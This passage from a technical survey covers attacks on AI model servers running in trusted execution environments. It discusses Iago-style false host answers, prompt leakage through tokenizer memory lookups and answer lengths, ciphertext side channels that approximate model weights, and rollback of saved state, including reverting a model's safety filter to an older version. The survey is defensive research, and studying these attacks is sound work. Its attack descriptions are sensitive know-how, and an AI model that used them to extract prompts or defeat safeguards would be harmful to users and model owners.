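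The study calls this a virtual-machine version of an Iago attack. This broader use of the term seems fair, because the host supplies a false number and trusted code acts on it. The usual remedy also applies, so the driver should compare each length and address with what it originally allocated. The consequences can be worse than in a single application, because a driver runs in the guest's kernel and an attacker who takes it over can reach everything in the virtual machine.

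### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to check for a particular known attack. *TrustShadow* (2017), a system for Arm processors, compares every memory address that the kernel returns with the memory the program already uses, and stops the program if they overlap. Cui and colleagues found that by 2021 almost all forwarding layers had such a check, so the 2013 attack on the allocator is largely blocked. Checkoway and Shacham had warned that this check might not be enough, because programs sometimes have good reasons to place new memory over old, and because they believed that variants of the attack could work without any overlap.

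Haven introduced another defence, a narrow interface between the enclave and the host. By Cui and colleagues' count, Graphene-SGX forwarded only 37 kinds of call to the host. SGX-LKL goes further and puts a complete file system in the enclave, so the host only stores and returns blocks of data.

Running the file system inside the enclave enlarges the trusted computing base, as Orenbach, Raveh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Securing Access to Untrusted Services From TEEs with GateKeeper*. SGX-LKL's default file system alone has about 36,000 lines of code. The operator also can't use the host's ordinary backup tools on individual files, and security patches reach the enclave's copy of the file system late. The block interface still needs its own checks, and researchers have found vulnerabilities there too.

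Orenbach and colleagues took the other route with GateKeeper, which leaves the file system on the host and checks its answers. It works in three steps:

1. A developer writes a model of the service. For a file system, the model records which files exist, how large they are and which ones are open, and it defines how each call may change those facts.
2. A compiler turns the model into checking code that runs inside the enclave. The code compares each answer from the host with the model and rejects any that the model does not allow.
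3. The developer tests the model with existing test suites for the real service. If the checking code rejects a correct Linux file system, the model is too strict. To find places where the model is too loose, the compiler also produces a mock file system from it, which should pass the same tests.

The file-system model has 1,226 lines of code, and the enclave must trust 6,173 lines in total to use it. That is about a sixth the size of SGX-LKL's default file system, although the model supports fewer features. This gives some support to Ports and Garfinkel's view that checking an operation is easier than performing it. Checkoway and Shacham suspected that the difference was smaller than people thought, but they mainly had in mind harder tasks such as memory management, which GateKeeper does not model.

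In tests with Graphene-SGX, the checks added less than 10% to file read and write times and about 60% to file creation time. The slowdown was negligible for the SQLite database and for Memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory. GateKeeper and the file-system model took about a person-year to build, while an undergraduate wrote the lock models in about a month. The file-system model works only for programs that access files from a single thread. The lock models can't check timeouts, because SGX has no trusted clock.

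GateKeeper also produces false answers for testing. Orenbach and colleagues tried 4,000 of them on Graphene-SGX, the system that had done best in the *Emilia* review, and found one new flaw. Graphene-SGX stored its integrity data for each file under a number supplied by the host, without checking whether another open file already had that number. GateKeeper's checking code catches this false answer. Manual review can evidently miss a flaw that depends on earlier calls, even in a well-designed layer.

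Formal proof offers more certainty. *BesFS* (2018) presents a file-system interface for enclaves with a machine-checked proof that it protects integrity, and its case study uses code from Torch, a machine-learning library. According to Orenbach and colleagues, the approach requires extensive expertise in formal methods and manual translation of the model into C. The proof would not cover a mistake in that translation.

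For network traffic, Liu and colleagues recommend systems such as RAKIS, which stop the host from reading or altering data as it enters and leaves an SGX enclave. But encryption alone does not make the accompanying lengths and descriptors trustworthy, and Cui and colleagues found that the host can use these to attack even a program that already treats the network as hostile.

Van Bulck and colleagues also suggest that an enclave destroy its secrets or stop working after the first invalid pointer. Most of the runtimes they studied only rejected the pointer, which let the host try again, and at least one of their attacks needed hundreds of attempts. The stricter response seems worthwhile for a model owner, because the enclave can fetch the key to the weights again after a fresh attestation.

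### The host answers that a model server needs

A model server probably depends on fewer kinds of host answer than a database or a web server. It needs the time to check whether a certificate has expired, and Liu and colleagues found that errors in the host's clock can affect Gramine, Mystikos and Occlum. It needs randomness for the keys that protect prompts and the delivery of the weights, and this should come from a trusted source such as the processor. It also needs a lot of memory, mostly at startup, and must check that each new region is really free. When it loads the weights or receives a prompt, it uses device descriptors, which give the address and length of each transfer from a virtual disk or network card. The drivers must check these descriptors even if the data is encrypted. A server that computes on GPUs must check the GPUs' answers too.

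## Information leakage: what the host learns without reading memory

Even if a program checks every answer it gets, the host still sees the program's requests and shares a processor with it. Leakage is what the host can infer from sizes, times, addresses and access patterns while all the content stays encrypted. In direct disclosure, a flaw gives the host the content itself, as when one container can read another's memory. Repairing the flaw ends direct disclosure, but leakage comes from a program's normal behaviour, so a defence has to change that behaviour, usually by adding dummy data or unnecessary work.

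### File accesses and network packets

Gramine keeps its encrypted files on the host, so the host sees each file's name and the position and order of every read and write. Liu and colleagues point out that, on a database server, these positions can show which parts of the data someone is looking up.

Occlum's in-enclave file system hides individual file operations from the host. It also caches file data, which speeds up disk access and reduces the number of requests that reach the host. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much this reduces the leak. They recommend that developers also let users turn off any calls to the host that a program doesn't need.

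A model server probably leaks less this way than a database does. It reads the weights once, at startup, in an order that does not depend on their values or on any prompt. The host learns the size of the file, and therefore roughly how many weights the model has. But if the server also searches documents to answer questions, it leaks information as a database does, because the documents it opens depend on what the user asked.

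Network packet lengths and timing leak information in a similar way. This is more serious for a language model because the packets carry the conversation.

### The length and timing of an answer

Encryption hides a message's content but, by default, not its length. The length of an answer can reveal something about the question, because a request for a yes or no produces less text than a request for an essay. Many chatbots also stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If each token travels in its own packet, an observer can see the length of every token and the time between tokens. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting the software that converts text into tokens, cites earlier attacks that infer characteristics of a prompt from lengths alone. Anyone on the network path can observe these lengths and times, so the host has no special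 advantage, and a TEE does not help.

In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues at Trail of Bits (2025) reported this weakness in a real service. Meta had hired the firm to examine a system that summarises WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. The system did not mask the size of the model's output. The auditors were concerned that insiders could deploy a model trained to give unusually long answers to messages containing certain words, then look for long answers in the encrypted traffic.

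The reviewers rated the problem as low in severity and high in difficulty. Meta agreed, saying that such an attack would be sophisticated and would reveal minimal information about unidentified users. The problem was still unresolved in the final report. The low rating seems reasonable for a service that hides who is sending each request, but it would be harder to defend if the host knew which customer was behind each connection.

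The usual remedy is padding, which adds meaningless bytes so that messages of similar length become the same length. The auditors suggested Padmé, a padding scheme with little overhead, and in the longer term a strict maximum length and some random padding. Padding uses extra bandwidth, and rounding lengths up to coarser steps hides more information but uses more of it.

Batching, or sending several tokens together at regular intervals, hides the length and timing of individual tokens but delays the output. If a model produces a token every 30 milliseconds and the server sends ten at a time, the first token in each group is held for 270 milliseconds. The total length of the answer remains visible unless the server pads it.

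### How tokenization can reveal a prompt

Before a model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer has to turn the text into numbered pieces. It usually runs on the ordinary processor, even if the model runs on a GPU. Many current language models use byte-pair encoding, which works as follows:

1. The tokenizer splits the text into words and each word into characters, and looks up each character's number in a vocabulary table.
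2. It looks up each pair of neighbouring pieces in a merge table, which lists the pairs that can be joined and their priority.
3. It joins the pair with the highest priority, then checks the new neighbours, and continues until it finds no more pairs to join.

Lee and colleagues use "BPE" with a leading space as an example. The tokenizer starts with four pieces (the space, B, P and E) and looks up the three neighbouring pairs. It joins the space to the B, then P to E. After the first merge, it looks up a pair that begins with the new piece, so an observer who sees that lookup can tell which merge took place.

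Memory encryption hides the contents of the tables but not which parts the processor uses. The contents are public, and the tables stay at the same addresses until the server restarts, so a host that knows which entry is at which address can follow the merges and reconstruct the text. Most of a language model's own arithmetic does not leak information this way, because matrix multiplication accesses the same sequence of addresses whatever the numbers are.

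*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a host can reconstruct the prompts sent to a language model running in an Intel TDX guest. The host followed the guest's memory accesses in units of 64 bytes, using the shared processor caches and functions that Intel provides for managing memory. Prompts reconstructed from a single recording each had an average similarity to the original of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. The guest's software was unmodified, and its memory stayed encrypted.

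In the standard set-up, each guest had only one virtual processor. Recordings from a busy server that tokenizes many prompts at once could be harder to interpret. A larger model would probably give no extra protection, because the leak is in the tokenizer.

The WhatsApp auditors had warned in 2025 that the tokenizer in Meta's system might leak this way on AMD hardware, but did not test this. Meta said it would follow the research and keep hardening the system.

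Intel excludes such side channels from TDX's threat model. In its security announcement *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responded that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack if developers follow its side-channel guidance. That is true in principle, but following the guidance means replacing much of an ordinary tokenizer, which consists largely of lookups that depend on secret text.

The model's answers are at similar risk because the server has to convert the output tokens back into text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) presents a way to reconstruct the outputs of locally run models from traces of cache activity.

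### Hiding the lookups

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) makes a program's memory accesses look the same whatever data it is using. Square-root ORAM, the version behind OTRO, keeps the table and some dummy entries in a secretly shuffled order, along with a small separate store of recently used entries. For each lookup, the program scans the whole store and then reads one unused slot from the table. That slot holds the entry it wants, or a dummy if the entry is already in the store. An observer sees a scan and one apparently random read each time. After a fixed number of lookups, the program runs out of unused slots and has to shuffle everything again.

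Hornetz and colleagues built a protected tokenizer on another kind of ORAM and called its overhead acceptable. Lee and colleagues found that it took 53 to 369 times the tokenizer's usual time. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because tokenization normally takes only 3–10% of the time before the first token of an answer appears. But even a tuned version of this approach made Lee and colleagues' tokenizer 19.3 times slower, and users waited on average 3.1 times as long for the first token.

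Square-root ORAM made the tokenizer 114.1 times slower with reshuffling, but only 3.6 times slower without it. OTRO is designed so that users don't have to wait for the reshuffling. Because a tokenizer never changes its tables, the server can keep many copies, each shuffled differently, and reshuffle the used ones while others handle new lookups. OTRO also divides long prompts into chunks, so the processor tokenizes one chunk while the GPU works on the previous one.

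Lee and colleagues tested the system on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, 2,000-word prompts | 1.8 to 2.1 times the unprotected wait for three of the four models |
| Wait for the first token, 100,000-word prompts | 2.4% to 4.1% shorter for the same three models |
| Wait for the first token with Gemma-3-4B, prompts over 16,000 words | 1.4 to 1.9 times the unprotected wait |
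| Requests per second at full load, Llama-3.1-8B | Within 2% of the unprotected server |
| Slowest 1% of waits for the first token at lighter loads, Llama-3.1-8B | Up to 27.7% longer |
| Extra memory for the tokenizer | 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes, and more during reshuffling |
| Time between output tokens, with protected detokenization | Within 1% of normal |

The shorter waits for very long prompts seem to come from overlapping tokenization with the GPU's work, not from hiding the lookups. An unprotected server could use the same overlap. Gemma-3-4B did worse because the GPU processes prompts for such a small model faster than the processor can reshuffle the tables. This limit is unlikely to affect the largest models, which process prompts more slowly.

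At least for throughput, the protection adds less overhead than the TEE itself. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that running language models in confidential mode reduced throughput by 4–8% on H100 GPUs and by less than 10% on Intel processors.

OTRO hides which table entries the tokenizer uses, but not how long its instructions take. Hess and colleagues suggested tokenizing on the user's phone instead, so that the TEE receives only token numbers. The server still has to look up each token's embedding in another table. Lee and colleagues cite attacks that recovered tokens from those lookups when they went through a processor's caches. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU would hide its table accesses from the host, but doing so made tokenization 631.7 times slower.

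Hornetz and colleagues also propose detecting the attack from inside the confidential virtual machine by watching for the unusually high number of page faults and cache misses it causes. A change to how the processor labels cached data would block two of their four attack techniques, but only in new hardware.

### How much the length of a prompt reveals

Even with the lookups hidden, the host can see how long a prompt is and how many lookups it requires. Lee and colleagues measured what this reveals for a host that already has a list of 20,000 real prompts and wants to know which one a user has sent. If every prompt is equally likely, the host's initial uncertainty is log₂ 20,000, or 14.29 bits. Knowing the length in bytes removes 8.75 bits:

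14.29 − 8.75 = 5.54 bits, or about 46 remaining candidates.

The exact number of lookups removes another 3.94 bits of uncertainty, which leaves about three candidates. OTRO therefore adds dummy lookups to round the number up to the next multiple of 1,600, which brings the uncertainty back to 5.53 bits. This takes at most 91.5 milliseconds, much of which can overlap with the GPU's work.

The prompt's length is much harder to hide. For prompts longer than 500 bytes, knowing the length narrows the list to about two candidates on average. Hiding it completely would require padding every prompt to the model's maximum length. For Llama 3.1, with a limit of 128,000 tokens and about 15.5 lookups per token, that would take two million lookups per request, or nearly two minutes at OTRO's measured speed. A service would do better to pad prompts to a few standard sizes.

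A real host rarely has a list that contains the exact prompt, so these figures exaggerate the ordinary risk. They are more realistic when the possible messages are few and known in advance, as with standard forms or a widely shared document.

### Repeated values in encrypted memory

Some hosts can also read the ciphertext in a guest's memory. To keep memory fast, current TEEs use deterministic encryption, which always gives the same result for the same value at the same address. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, write the calculation as

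c = P(v ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a),

where v is the value, a is its address, T(a) is a mask computed from the address, P is the encryption function, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and c is the ciphertext. Nothing in the formula changes with time. If a program writes to an address twice and the ciphertext stays the same, the host knows that the two values were equal. This is a ciphertext side channel. Researchers had already used it to recover private keys from encryption software on AMD SEV. Peng, Li and Zhang, in *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, trace this and other ciphertext attacks to flaws in the design of memory encryption, and analyse another TEE, Hygon's CSV.

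A model's weights are less exposed than a key. The server loads them once and doesn't rewrite them, so the repeated values come from the model's intermediate results, which reflect the weights only indirectly. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate network, called a hyper-network, to turn a record of repeated values into weights for a new model that does the same task as the original. They did not try to recover the exact weights.

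Tests of the method covered networks that recognise digits, objects or diseases in chest X-rays, or that predict share prices. On tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would be right about half the time, the generated models were right 77–97% of the time and the originals 90–98%. On an image task with ten possible answers, a simple generated model scored 68–73%, but a vote among 21 of them reached 91–94%. The attack needed as few as one recorded run for a two-way task and ten for a ten-way task, and the attacker didn't have to send the model any queries.

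The results are weaker evidence about deployed systems than they may appear. For the networks that ran entirely inside the TEE, Yuan and colleagues simulated the recordings because the precise recording tool did not yet work with AMD's current firmware. For a vision transformer, they made real recordings with a coarser tool, but they protected and recovered only the attention layers.

The method also seems unlikely to scale to a large language model. It compresses all the information it extracts about the original model into 64 numbers. That may be enough to identify which of several simple tasks a network performs, but it can't hold what a model with a trillion weights has learned. As published, *HyperTheft* is evidence that protected computations leak some information about the weights, and that an attacker can sometimes use that information to build a substitute for a small model.

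Chip makers have since made this harder to do in software. According to Hornetz and colleagues, Intel TDX returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read a guest's private memory, to prevent ciphertext side channels. AMD's newer processors offer a similar feature for SEV-SNP, called ciphertext hiding. When it is on, host software can't read the ciphertext that *HyperTheft* needs. Older AMD machines remain exposed, so a model owner should check that the feature is present and enabled before releasing a key. The encryption is still deterministic, and the feature doesn't stop a hardware probe on the memory connections. It also doesn't hide addresses, so it would not protect a tokenizer.

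### Users' data and weights

The published evidence is much worse for users than for model owners:

| What the host observes | Users' data | Weights | Models in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| File names, positions and order | At risk if file accesses depend on the request; Liu and colleagues give no measurements | No loss shown | No language model tested |
| Length and timing of answers | Hints about a conversation | No loss shown | WhatsApp's summariser; Hess and colleagues did not carry out an attack |
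| Length of prompts | Identifies some prompts from a known list | No loss shown | Llama 3.1's tokenizer |
| Tokenizer lookups | Most of a prompt's text | No loss shown | Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 |
| Repeated ciphertext | Better guesses about what was in the training data | Working substitutes, but not copies | Small networks, and attention layers of a vision transformer |

Prompts are easier to leak than weights partly because they are much smaller. A prompt may contain a few hundred bytes, and a single recording can reveal most of them. A terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits. Even if the length of each answer revealed ten bits about the weights, which nobody has shown, a host would need 800 billion answers to collect them all.

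The regular pattern of the calculations also protects the weights, but some designs give this up for speed. Servers that exploit sparsity skip the parts of a calculation that contribute little to the answer, and the parts they skip can depend on the prompt. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes extracting tokens from such servers, so here too the demonstrated leak is of users' data rather than the weights.

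A model's architecture is easier to steal than its weights. *DNN Latency Sequencing* describes a method for extracting the number and types of a network's layers from SGX enclaves by interrupting the program after each instruction. An owner may want to keep the architecture secret, but a competitor who obtained it would still have to train the model.

An owner who cares only about the weights therefore has little reason to add padding or oblivious lookups, though ciphertext hiding is worth requiring. A service that promises to keep prompts private from its own host needs to protect the tokenizer first, because researchers have recovered nearly complete text from it.

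## Rollback: old state presented as current

In a rollback, the host presents an old but validly encrypted or signed state as the current one. Unlike watching sizes and timings, this changes what the program reads, but the host doesn't have to forge anything. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an enclave that guards a bank balance of 300. The account holder pays out 100 and then 200, and the enclave saves a balance of zero. If the host restarts the enclave and supplies the first saved file, the account holder can spend the money again.

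Encryption and authentication do not prevent rollback, because an old file is still genuine. An authentication code shows that the data is intact and came from a holder of the key, but not when the enclave wrote it.

A running TEE can detect some rollbacks. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes online attacks, which happen while the application runs, from offline attacks, which begin with a crash. During an online attack, the application can compare what it reads with integrity data in its own protected memory. A crash wipes that memory, so after a restart the application depends on what the host gives it and can't tell an offline rollback from an ordinary power failure. Chockler and Gotsman likewise say that TEEs in general protect a program only while it executes.

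Chu and colleagues define a rollback attack as one that changes disk reads so that they reflect only a prefix of earlier operations. If the program has made the writes w₁, …, wₙ, it sees the disk as it stood after w₁, …, wₖ, for some k < n. Replayed attestation reports and replay on the memory bus are related problems with different remedies.

### Freshness, atomicity and forking

Atomicity, a separate guarantee from freshness, means that each write happens completely or not at all, so a crash never leaves a partly written file. A host that restores last week's complete file violates only freshness. A crash during a save can violate atomicity even on an honest machine, and a hostile host can choose when to cause the crash.

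In a fork, the host starts two copies of a program from the same saved state. Neither copy reads stale data at startup, so both pass a check made then. But if the saved state records that a customer has 100 requests left, the two copies will serve 200 between them. A defence against forking therefore has to check every update as well as the state at startup.

A program can also lose state without a rollback. Chu and colleagues describe a program that counts password attempts but doesn't force the new count onto the disk before checking the password. A well-timed crash loses the new count, and rollback protection would not help because nobody has restored an old disk.

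Chu and colleagues also distinguish rollback detection from rollback resistance. A program with detection never runs on stale data, but a rollback can still cause an outage, because the program may be unable to continue if the latest copy is gone. With resistance, the program recovers as if the attack had been an ordinary crash.

### Unfinished files in Gramine and Occlum

Liu and colleagues found a storage flaw in Gramine that involves both atomicity and freshness. Gramine's library for protected files has a cache inside the enclave for the parts of a file that a program is working on. When the cache fills up, the library writes some of these parts to the host's disk before the program has finished. The host can keep this intermediate snapshot and later supply it as the finished file, with valid encryption because Gramine produced it.

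For example, a truncated snapshot of "redis.conf", the configuration file of the Redis database, may lack the "requirepass" setting, which makes clients give a password. A server that starts from this snapshot can let clients in without one. Gramine did not check that a file was complete or that it was the latest version.

Occlum's disk design allowed the same kind of capture and replay. Liu and colleagues list a separate CVE for each system, but elsewhere in the paper they mention only one for both.

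The Redis example seems to require a program inside the TEE to write the configuration file. A file that the enclave only reads should never pass through an unfinished state. This inference from how the cache works suggests that a model server with a fixed configuration is less exposed than a database that rewrites its own.

Intel responded with a patch that allows larger caches, so that unfinished parts reach the disk less often. Gramine's developers are considering a cache that sets memory aside in advance. Liu and colleagues call both measures understandable but inadequate. A file larger than the cache still spills onto the disk, and a complete older version of the file passes every check whatever the cache size. They want storage that commits a group of writes only when the program's save request succeeds, and they cite MlsDisk, a virtual disk still in development, as one project working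 on such secure storage.

### Disks that accept old blocks

Mystikos protects files less well. Its ext2 file system relies on dm-verity, a Linux tool that checks read-only data, so it doesn't protect writes, and any changes disappear when the application exits. To keep its output, a program has to use the host file system, which Mystikos leaves unprotected. The host can read or edit those files directly, so it doesn't need to substitute an old copy.

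CoCo's optional authentication tags do not stop a rollback either. Liu and colleagues point out that the host can replay old data together with its old tags, which still match. Red Hat reached the same conclusion about confidential virtual machines in general. Under Linux's default disk encryption, a host can restore pieces as small as 16 bytes, so it can produce a mix of old and new data that never existed on the disk, as well as return the disk to an earlier state.

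Red Hat wrote in May 2026 that Linux seemed to have no good mechanism against rollback. That is probably fair for standard tools, although Chu and colleagues had built a research prototype for Linux a year earlier.

The LUKS2 flaw that Trail of Bits disclosed in October 2025 is related to rollback, but the host supplies false metadata rather than old metadata. A LUKS2 disk begins with a header that names the cipher, and eight confidential-computing systems used this header without authenticating it or checking its settings. The format also permits a null cipher, which leaves data unchanged. A host that could write to the disk could therefore make a guest treat an unencrypted disk as encrypted. The guest would then save its secrets in readable form and trust whatever contents the host had put there.

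Every fix starts by copying the header into protected memory, so the host can't change it after it has been checked. Trail of Bits prefers authenticating the whole header with a secret key, as Flashbots and Fortanix now do. Five other projects check that each setting has a safe value. A system can also include the header in its attestation. These seven projects all had patches by 30 October, about three weeks after the discovery. CoCo, the eighth, was still developing the affected feature.

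The disk-encryption tool has been only partly fixed. It now rejects the null cipher for the part of the header that protects the key but still accepts it for the data, so each system needs its own check. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw in Constellation, one of the eight systems, 8.3 out of 10 for severity. Trail of Bits also advised anyone who verifies attestation reports to reject the unpatched versions. Without that rule, a host could still launch the old release, which is genuine and has a valid measurement.

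### One hash for a terabyte

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, condenses a whole disk into one short value called the root. For four blocks A, B, C and D, with a hash function H, the calculation is

h₁ = H(H(A), H(B)), h₂ = H(H(C), H(D)), root = H(h₁, h₂).

To check block C, the TEE hashes the copy it received and combines that hash with H(D) to get h₂. It then combines h₂ with h₁ to compute a root, which it compares with the root it already holds. The host can store H(D) and h₁ because a false value for either would produce a different root. If the host restores the old block along with all its old hashes, the TEE computes the old root, which doesn't match the one it holds.

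A terabyte of weights in blocks of 4 KiB gives

10¹² ÷ 4,096 = 244,140,625 leaves.

The number of blocks lies between 2²⁷ and 2²⁸, so a binary tree over them is 28 levels deep. *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks* (2024) gives the total number of nodes as 2n − 1 for n leaves, which is about 488 million here. With 32-byte hashes, the tree takes 15.6 gigabytes, or 1.6% of the size of the weights. Checking one block on its own takes 28 neighbouring hashes, or 896 bytes. Trees with more branches at each node, such as Gramine's, are shallower.

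For read-only weights, the owner can calculate the root once and put it in the measured image or send it with the decryption key. The root never changes, so a restarted server needs no record of what happened before. Linux uses dm-verity this way to check boot disks. A single hash is enough for a server that always loads the whole file, but a tree lets the server check each block as it arrives.

Writable data takes more work to protect because each write changes a leaf and every hash on the path above it. A binary tree of this size needs 28 further hash calculations per write. Liu and colleagues warn that these cascading updates add considerable delay and use bandwidth, although keeping some of the hashes in protected memory reduces the work. *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (2025) describes the last step as saving the new root in secure, non-volatile memory. This is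 the difficult part for a TEE on someone else's machine, because if the root is on the host's disk, the host can restore an old root along with the old data.

### Counters that cannot go back

A monotonic counter is a number that software can increase but not decrease or reset. It lets a TEE check the age of its saved state as follows:

1. When the TEE saves its state, it increases the counter and includes the new value, n, in the authenticated file.
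2. After a restart, it opens the file supplied by the host and reads the value x stored inside.
3. It reads the trusted counter and accepts the file only if x = n.

*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains two drawbacks of using a counter to detect rollback. If the machine crashes after the counter increases but before the file reaches the disk, the newest file is one step behind the counter, and the TEE will report a rollback even though the host is honest. The counter also belongs to one machine, so moving the program elsewhere requires a migration procedure with help from a trusted party. That is awkward in a modern cloud, where the orchestrator often restarts services. Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024), in *CRISP*, note that each restart is an opportunity for rollback.

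Matetic and colleagues found that incrementing a counter on early SGX hardware took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the underlying memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. An enclave that saved its state every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in three days. Reinstalling Intel's platform software also deleted the counters.

Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, note that Intel TDX and AMD SEV do not include trusted counters, so a confidential virtual machine must get one elsewhere. One source is a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security component, but according to *CRISP*, TPM counters are slow and short-lived. Its designers chose a counter in the replay-protected memory of an eMMC flash chip, which is faster and lasts longer.

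### Counters spread over several machines

ROTE replaces the hardware counter with enclaves on other machines. Before an enclave accepts a new state, it sends the new counter value to the group, and the other enclaves store the value and confirm it. After a restart, the enclave asks the group for the latest value and compares it with the value in its file. The group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

members to tolerate f compromised and u unreachable ones. With one of each, that makes four. To roll back the state, an attacker would have to reset the whole group to its initial state.

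Angel, Basu and colleagues, in *Nimble*, built a similar service for cloud providers. It keeps a ledger to which an application can only add entries, and small trusted programs called endorsers hold the latest entry in TEE memory. Reading and writing work like this:

1. To save its state, the application writes the data to ordinary storage, together with the next position number and a signature covering both.
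2. It then adds a hash of the data to the ledger at that position. A majority of endorsers must sign the update.
3. To read the state back, the application sends a new random number. A majority of endorsers must sign the latest entry together with that number, which prevents the host from replaying an old reply.
4. The application checks that the stored data matches the hash and the position.

A crash between the first two steps leaves the storage one position ahead of the ledger. The application detects this case and completes the unfinished update, so an accidental crash doesn't look like an attack. The position number also prevents the host from applying an old write a second time.

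Nimble's trusted part has about 2,300 lines of code, and its developers formally verified the core protocol. Unlike ROTE, Nimble lets the cloud provider replace endorsers without weakening the protection.

ROLLBACCINE copies the disk's contents to other machines instead of storing only a hash, so it can recover the latest data after a rollback. It works below the file system and needs no changes to the application. It waits for the copy to finish only when the file system marks a write as one that must survive a crash, and it copies other writes in the background.

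| Method | Where measured | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SGX counter | One machine | 80–250 ms per increase, 60–140 ms per read |
| ROTE | Local network | 1–2 ms per update |
| ROTE | Machines in different regions | Hundreds of milliseconds |
| Nimble, data in memory | Three AMD TEEs in separate zones of Microsoft's cloud | Under 3.2 ms for 90% of requests |
| Nimble, data in Azure Table | The same | About 30–40 ms for a typical write, sometimes up to 2 seconds |
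| ROLLBACCINE | PostgreSQL, the Hadoop file system and a web-server test | At most 19% overhead |
| ROLLBACCINE | Mail-server test with constant forced saves | 71% throughput overhead, 2.7 times the latency |

The faster Nimble figure is a best case because the in-memory store had no backup copies. Chu and colleagues report that their system was 208 times as fast as Nimble, but this was for write-heavy workloads, and a model service writes relatively little.

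### Which parts of a model service need freshness

The published experiments concern databases, file systems and statistical queries. Nobody in this literature has rolled back a language-model server, so most of what follows for one comes from the definitions:

| State | What it needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A fixed root or hash | Follows from how hash trees work |
| Choice of release and safety settings | Revocation of old versions | Burke and colleagues' prototype for software releases |
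| Usage limits | A trusted count, updated before each answer | The PIN limit in Signal's key-recovery service |
| Privacy budget | A trusted record of the budget and the last answer | Jin and colleagues' experiment, described below |
| Logs | A trusted record of the latest entry | Burke and colleagues' design |
| Saved conversations | A trusted record of the latest version | Follows from the definition of rollback |

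If the server checks each block of the weights against a fixed root, the host gains nothing by replaying individual blocks from another version, because they would fail the check. But a complete older release has its own valid root and signature, and so does an older safety configuration, such as a content filter with a gap that the developer has since closed. The host needs only a saved copy of either to roll back to it.

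Burke and colleagues studied this problem for ordinary software. Administrators often have a good reason to return to an earlier release, such as when a new one crashes, so forbidding every return is impractical. The alternative is to authorise some returns and mark unsafe releases as ineligible. This fails if the list of eligible releases is on untrusted storage, because the host can present an old list with its matching old signature and make a withdrawn release look acceptable again.

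Rebound, Burke and colleagues' system, therefore includes the version history and the eligibility decisions in the latest authenticated state, and records every return to an earlier version in a tamper-evident log. Rebound added less than a second to simple software builds and less than 5% to the build time of complex ones.

A model owner may have an easier solution, because a server can't use the encrypted weights without a key. An owner that runs the key service can keep the list of withdrawn releases on its own machines and refuse to send their keys. For this to work, each release needs a separate key, and the service should check the weights and safety settings as one bundle so that the host can't combine new weights with an old filter. The server also has to contact the service at every start. If a TEE stores its key on the host's disk, sealed so that only the same code can open it,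 it can restart without contacting the service, and the owner can't withhold the key.

### Limits, budgets and records

Usage limits are the clearest example of state that must be current. Signal's key-recovery service lets users retrieve a secret with a short PIN and allows only a few wrong guesses. Angel and colleagues explain that a host could keep guessing if it could restore an earlier count of wrong guesses. A customer running a licensed model on its own machines could exceed a fixed request limit in the same way if the count were stored on the customer's disk.

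The best experimental evidence comes from Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Do Not Forget*. They studied differential privacy, a method that protects individuals in a dataset by adding random noise to each answer. Answer i has a privacy cost εᵢ, and the system must stop answering when the next cost would take the total over a budget B:

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ ≤ B.

Jin and colleagues ran such a system in an SGX enclave with 1,000 records and a budget of 10. The enclave kept the budget in an encrypted and authenticated file. When the budget ran out, they restarted the enclave with the original file, and it began answering again. This lets an analyst repeat a question and average the answers to reduce the noise. If the noise is independent each time, averaging N answers divides the mean squared error by N. For questions about income that each used 1 unit of the budget, the relative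 error started at about 0.1, so ten repetitions should reduce it to about 0.01. The measured error fell with repetition, as expected.

Their solution, ElephantDP, depends on the order of the steps:

1. The enclave calculates the answer and the remaining budget.
2. It saves the question, the answer and the budget on the host's disk, encrypted and with the next number in the sequence.
3. It asks a trusted counter service to record a hash of this state. The service accepts only the next number, so if the host has forked the enclave, only one copy succeeds.
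4. It sends the answer.

The enclave saves the answer because it might crash between the last two steps. Recalculating it would add new noise and give the analyst an extra sample, so the restarted enclave sends the saved answer.

ElephantDP took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long per query as an unprotected system and handled 15 to 160 queries a second. Only part of the slowdown came from ensuring freshness, because the unprotected system used no TEE or encryption, and most of the extra time went into starting the enclave and loading the data.

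A model server could enforce a usage limit in the same order, recording each request before answering it. The few milliseconds this adds matter little when an answer takes seconds. The server could also reserve a thousand requests at a time and update the trusted count once per batch. A crash would then waste the unused part of the batch, but it would never allow requests beyond the limit.

Rolling back a log removes its most recent entries. The remaining entries are all genuine, so an auditor sees an intact record that ends before the misuse. A fork could give two auditors different records. The auditor therefore needs the position and hash of the latest entry from a source that the host can't rewind, such as Nimble's ledger. Burke and colleagues also have a separate trusted monitor write the log, because an application that records its own actions can leave some out.

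If the host restores old copies of saved conversations, the service may load a conversation that the user has deleted or accept an old list of people allowed to see it, although restoring a copy doesn't let the host read it. The service can protect deleted conversations without a counter by encrypting each conversation with a separate key and keeping the keys outside the host's control. Destroying a key then makes every old copy of that conversation unreadable.

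## Attestation and orchestration: what is measured and what the host supplies later

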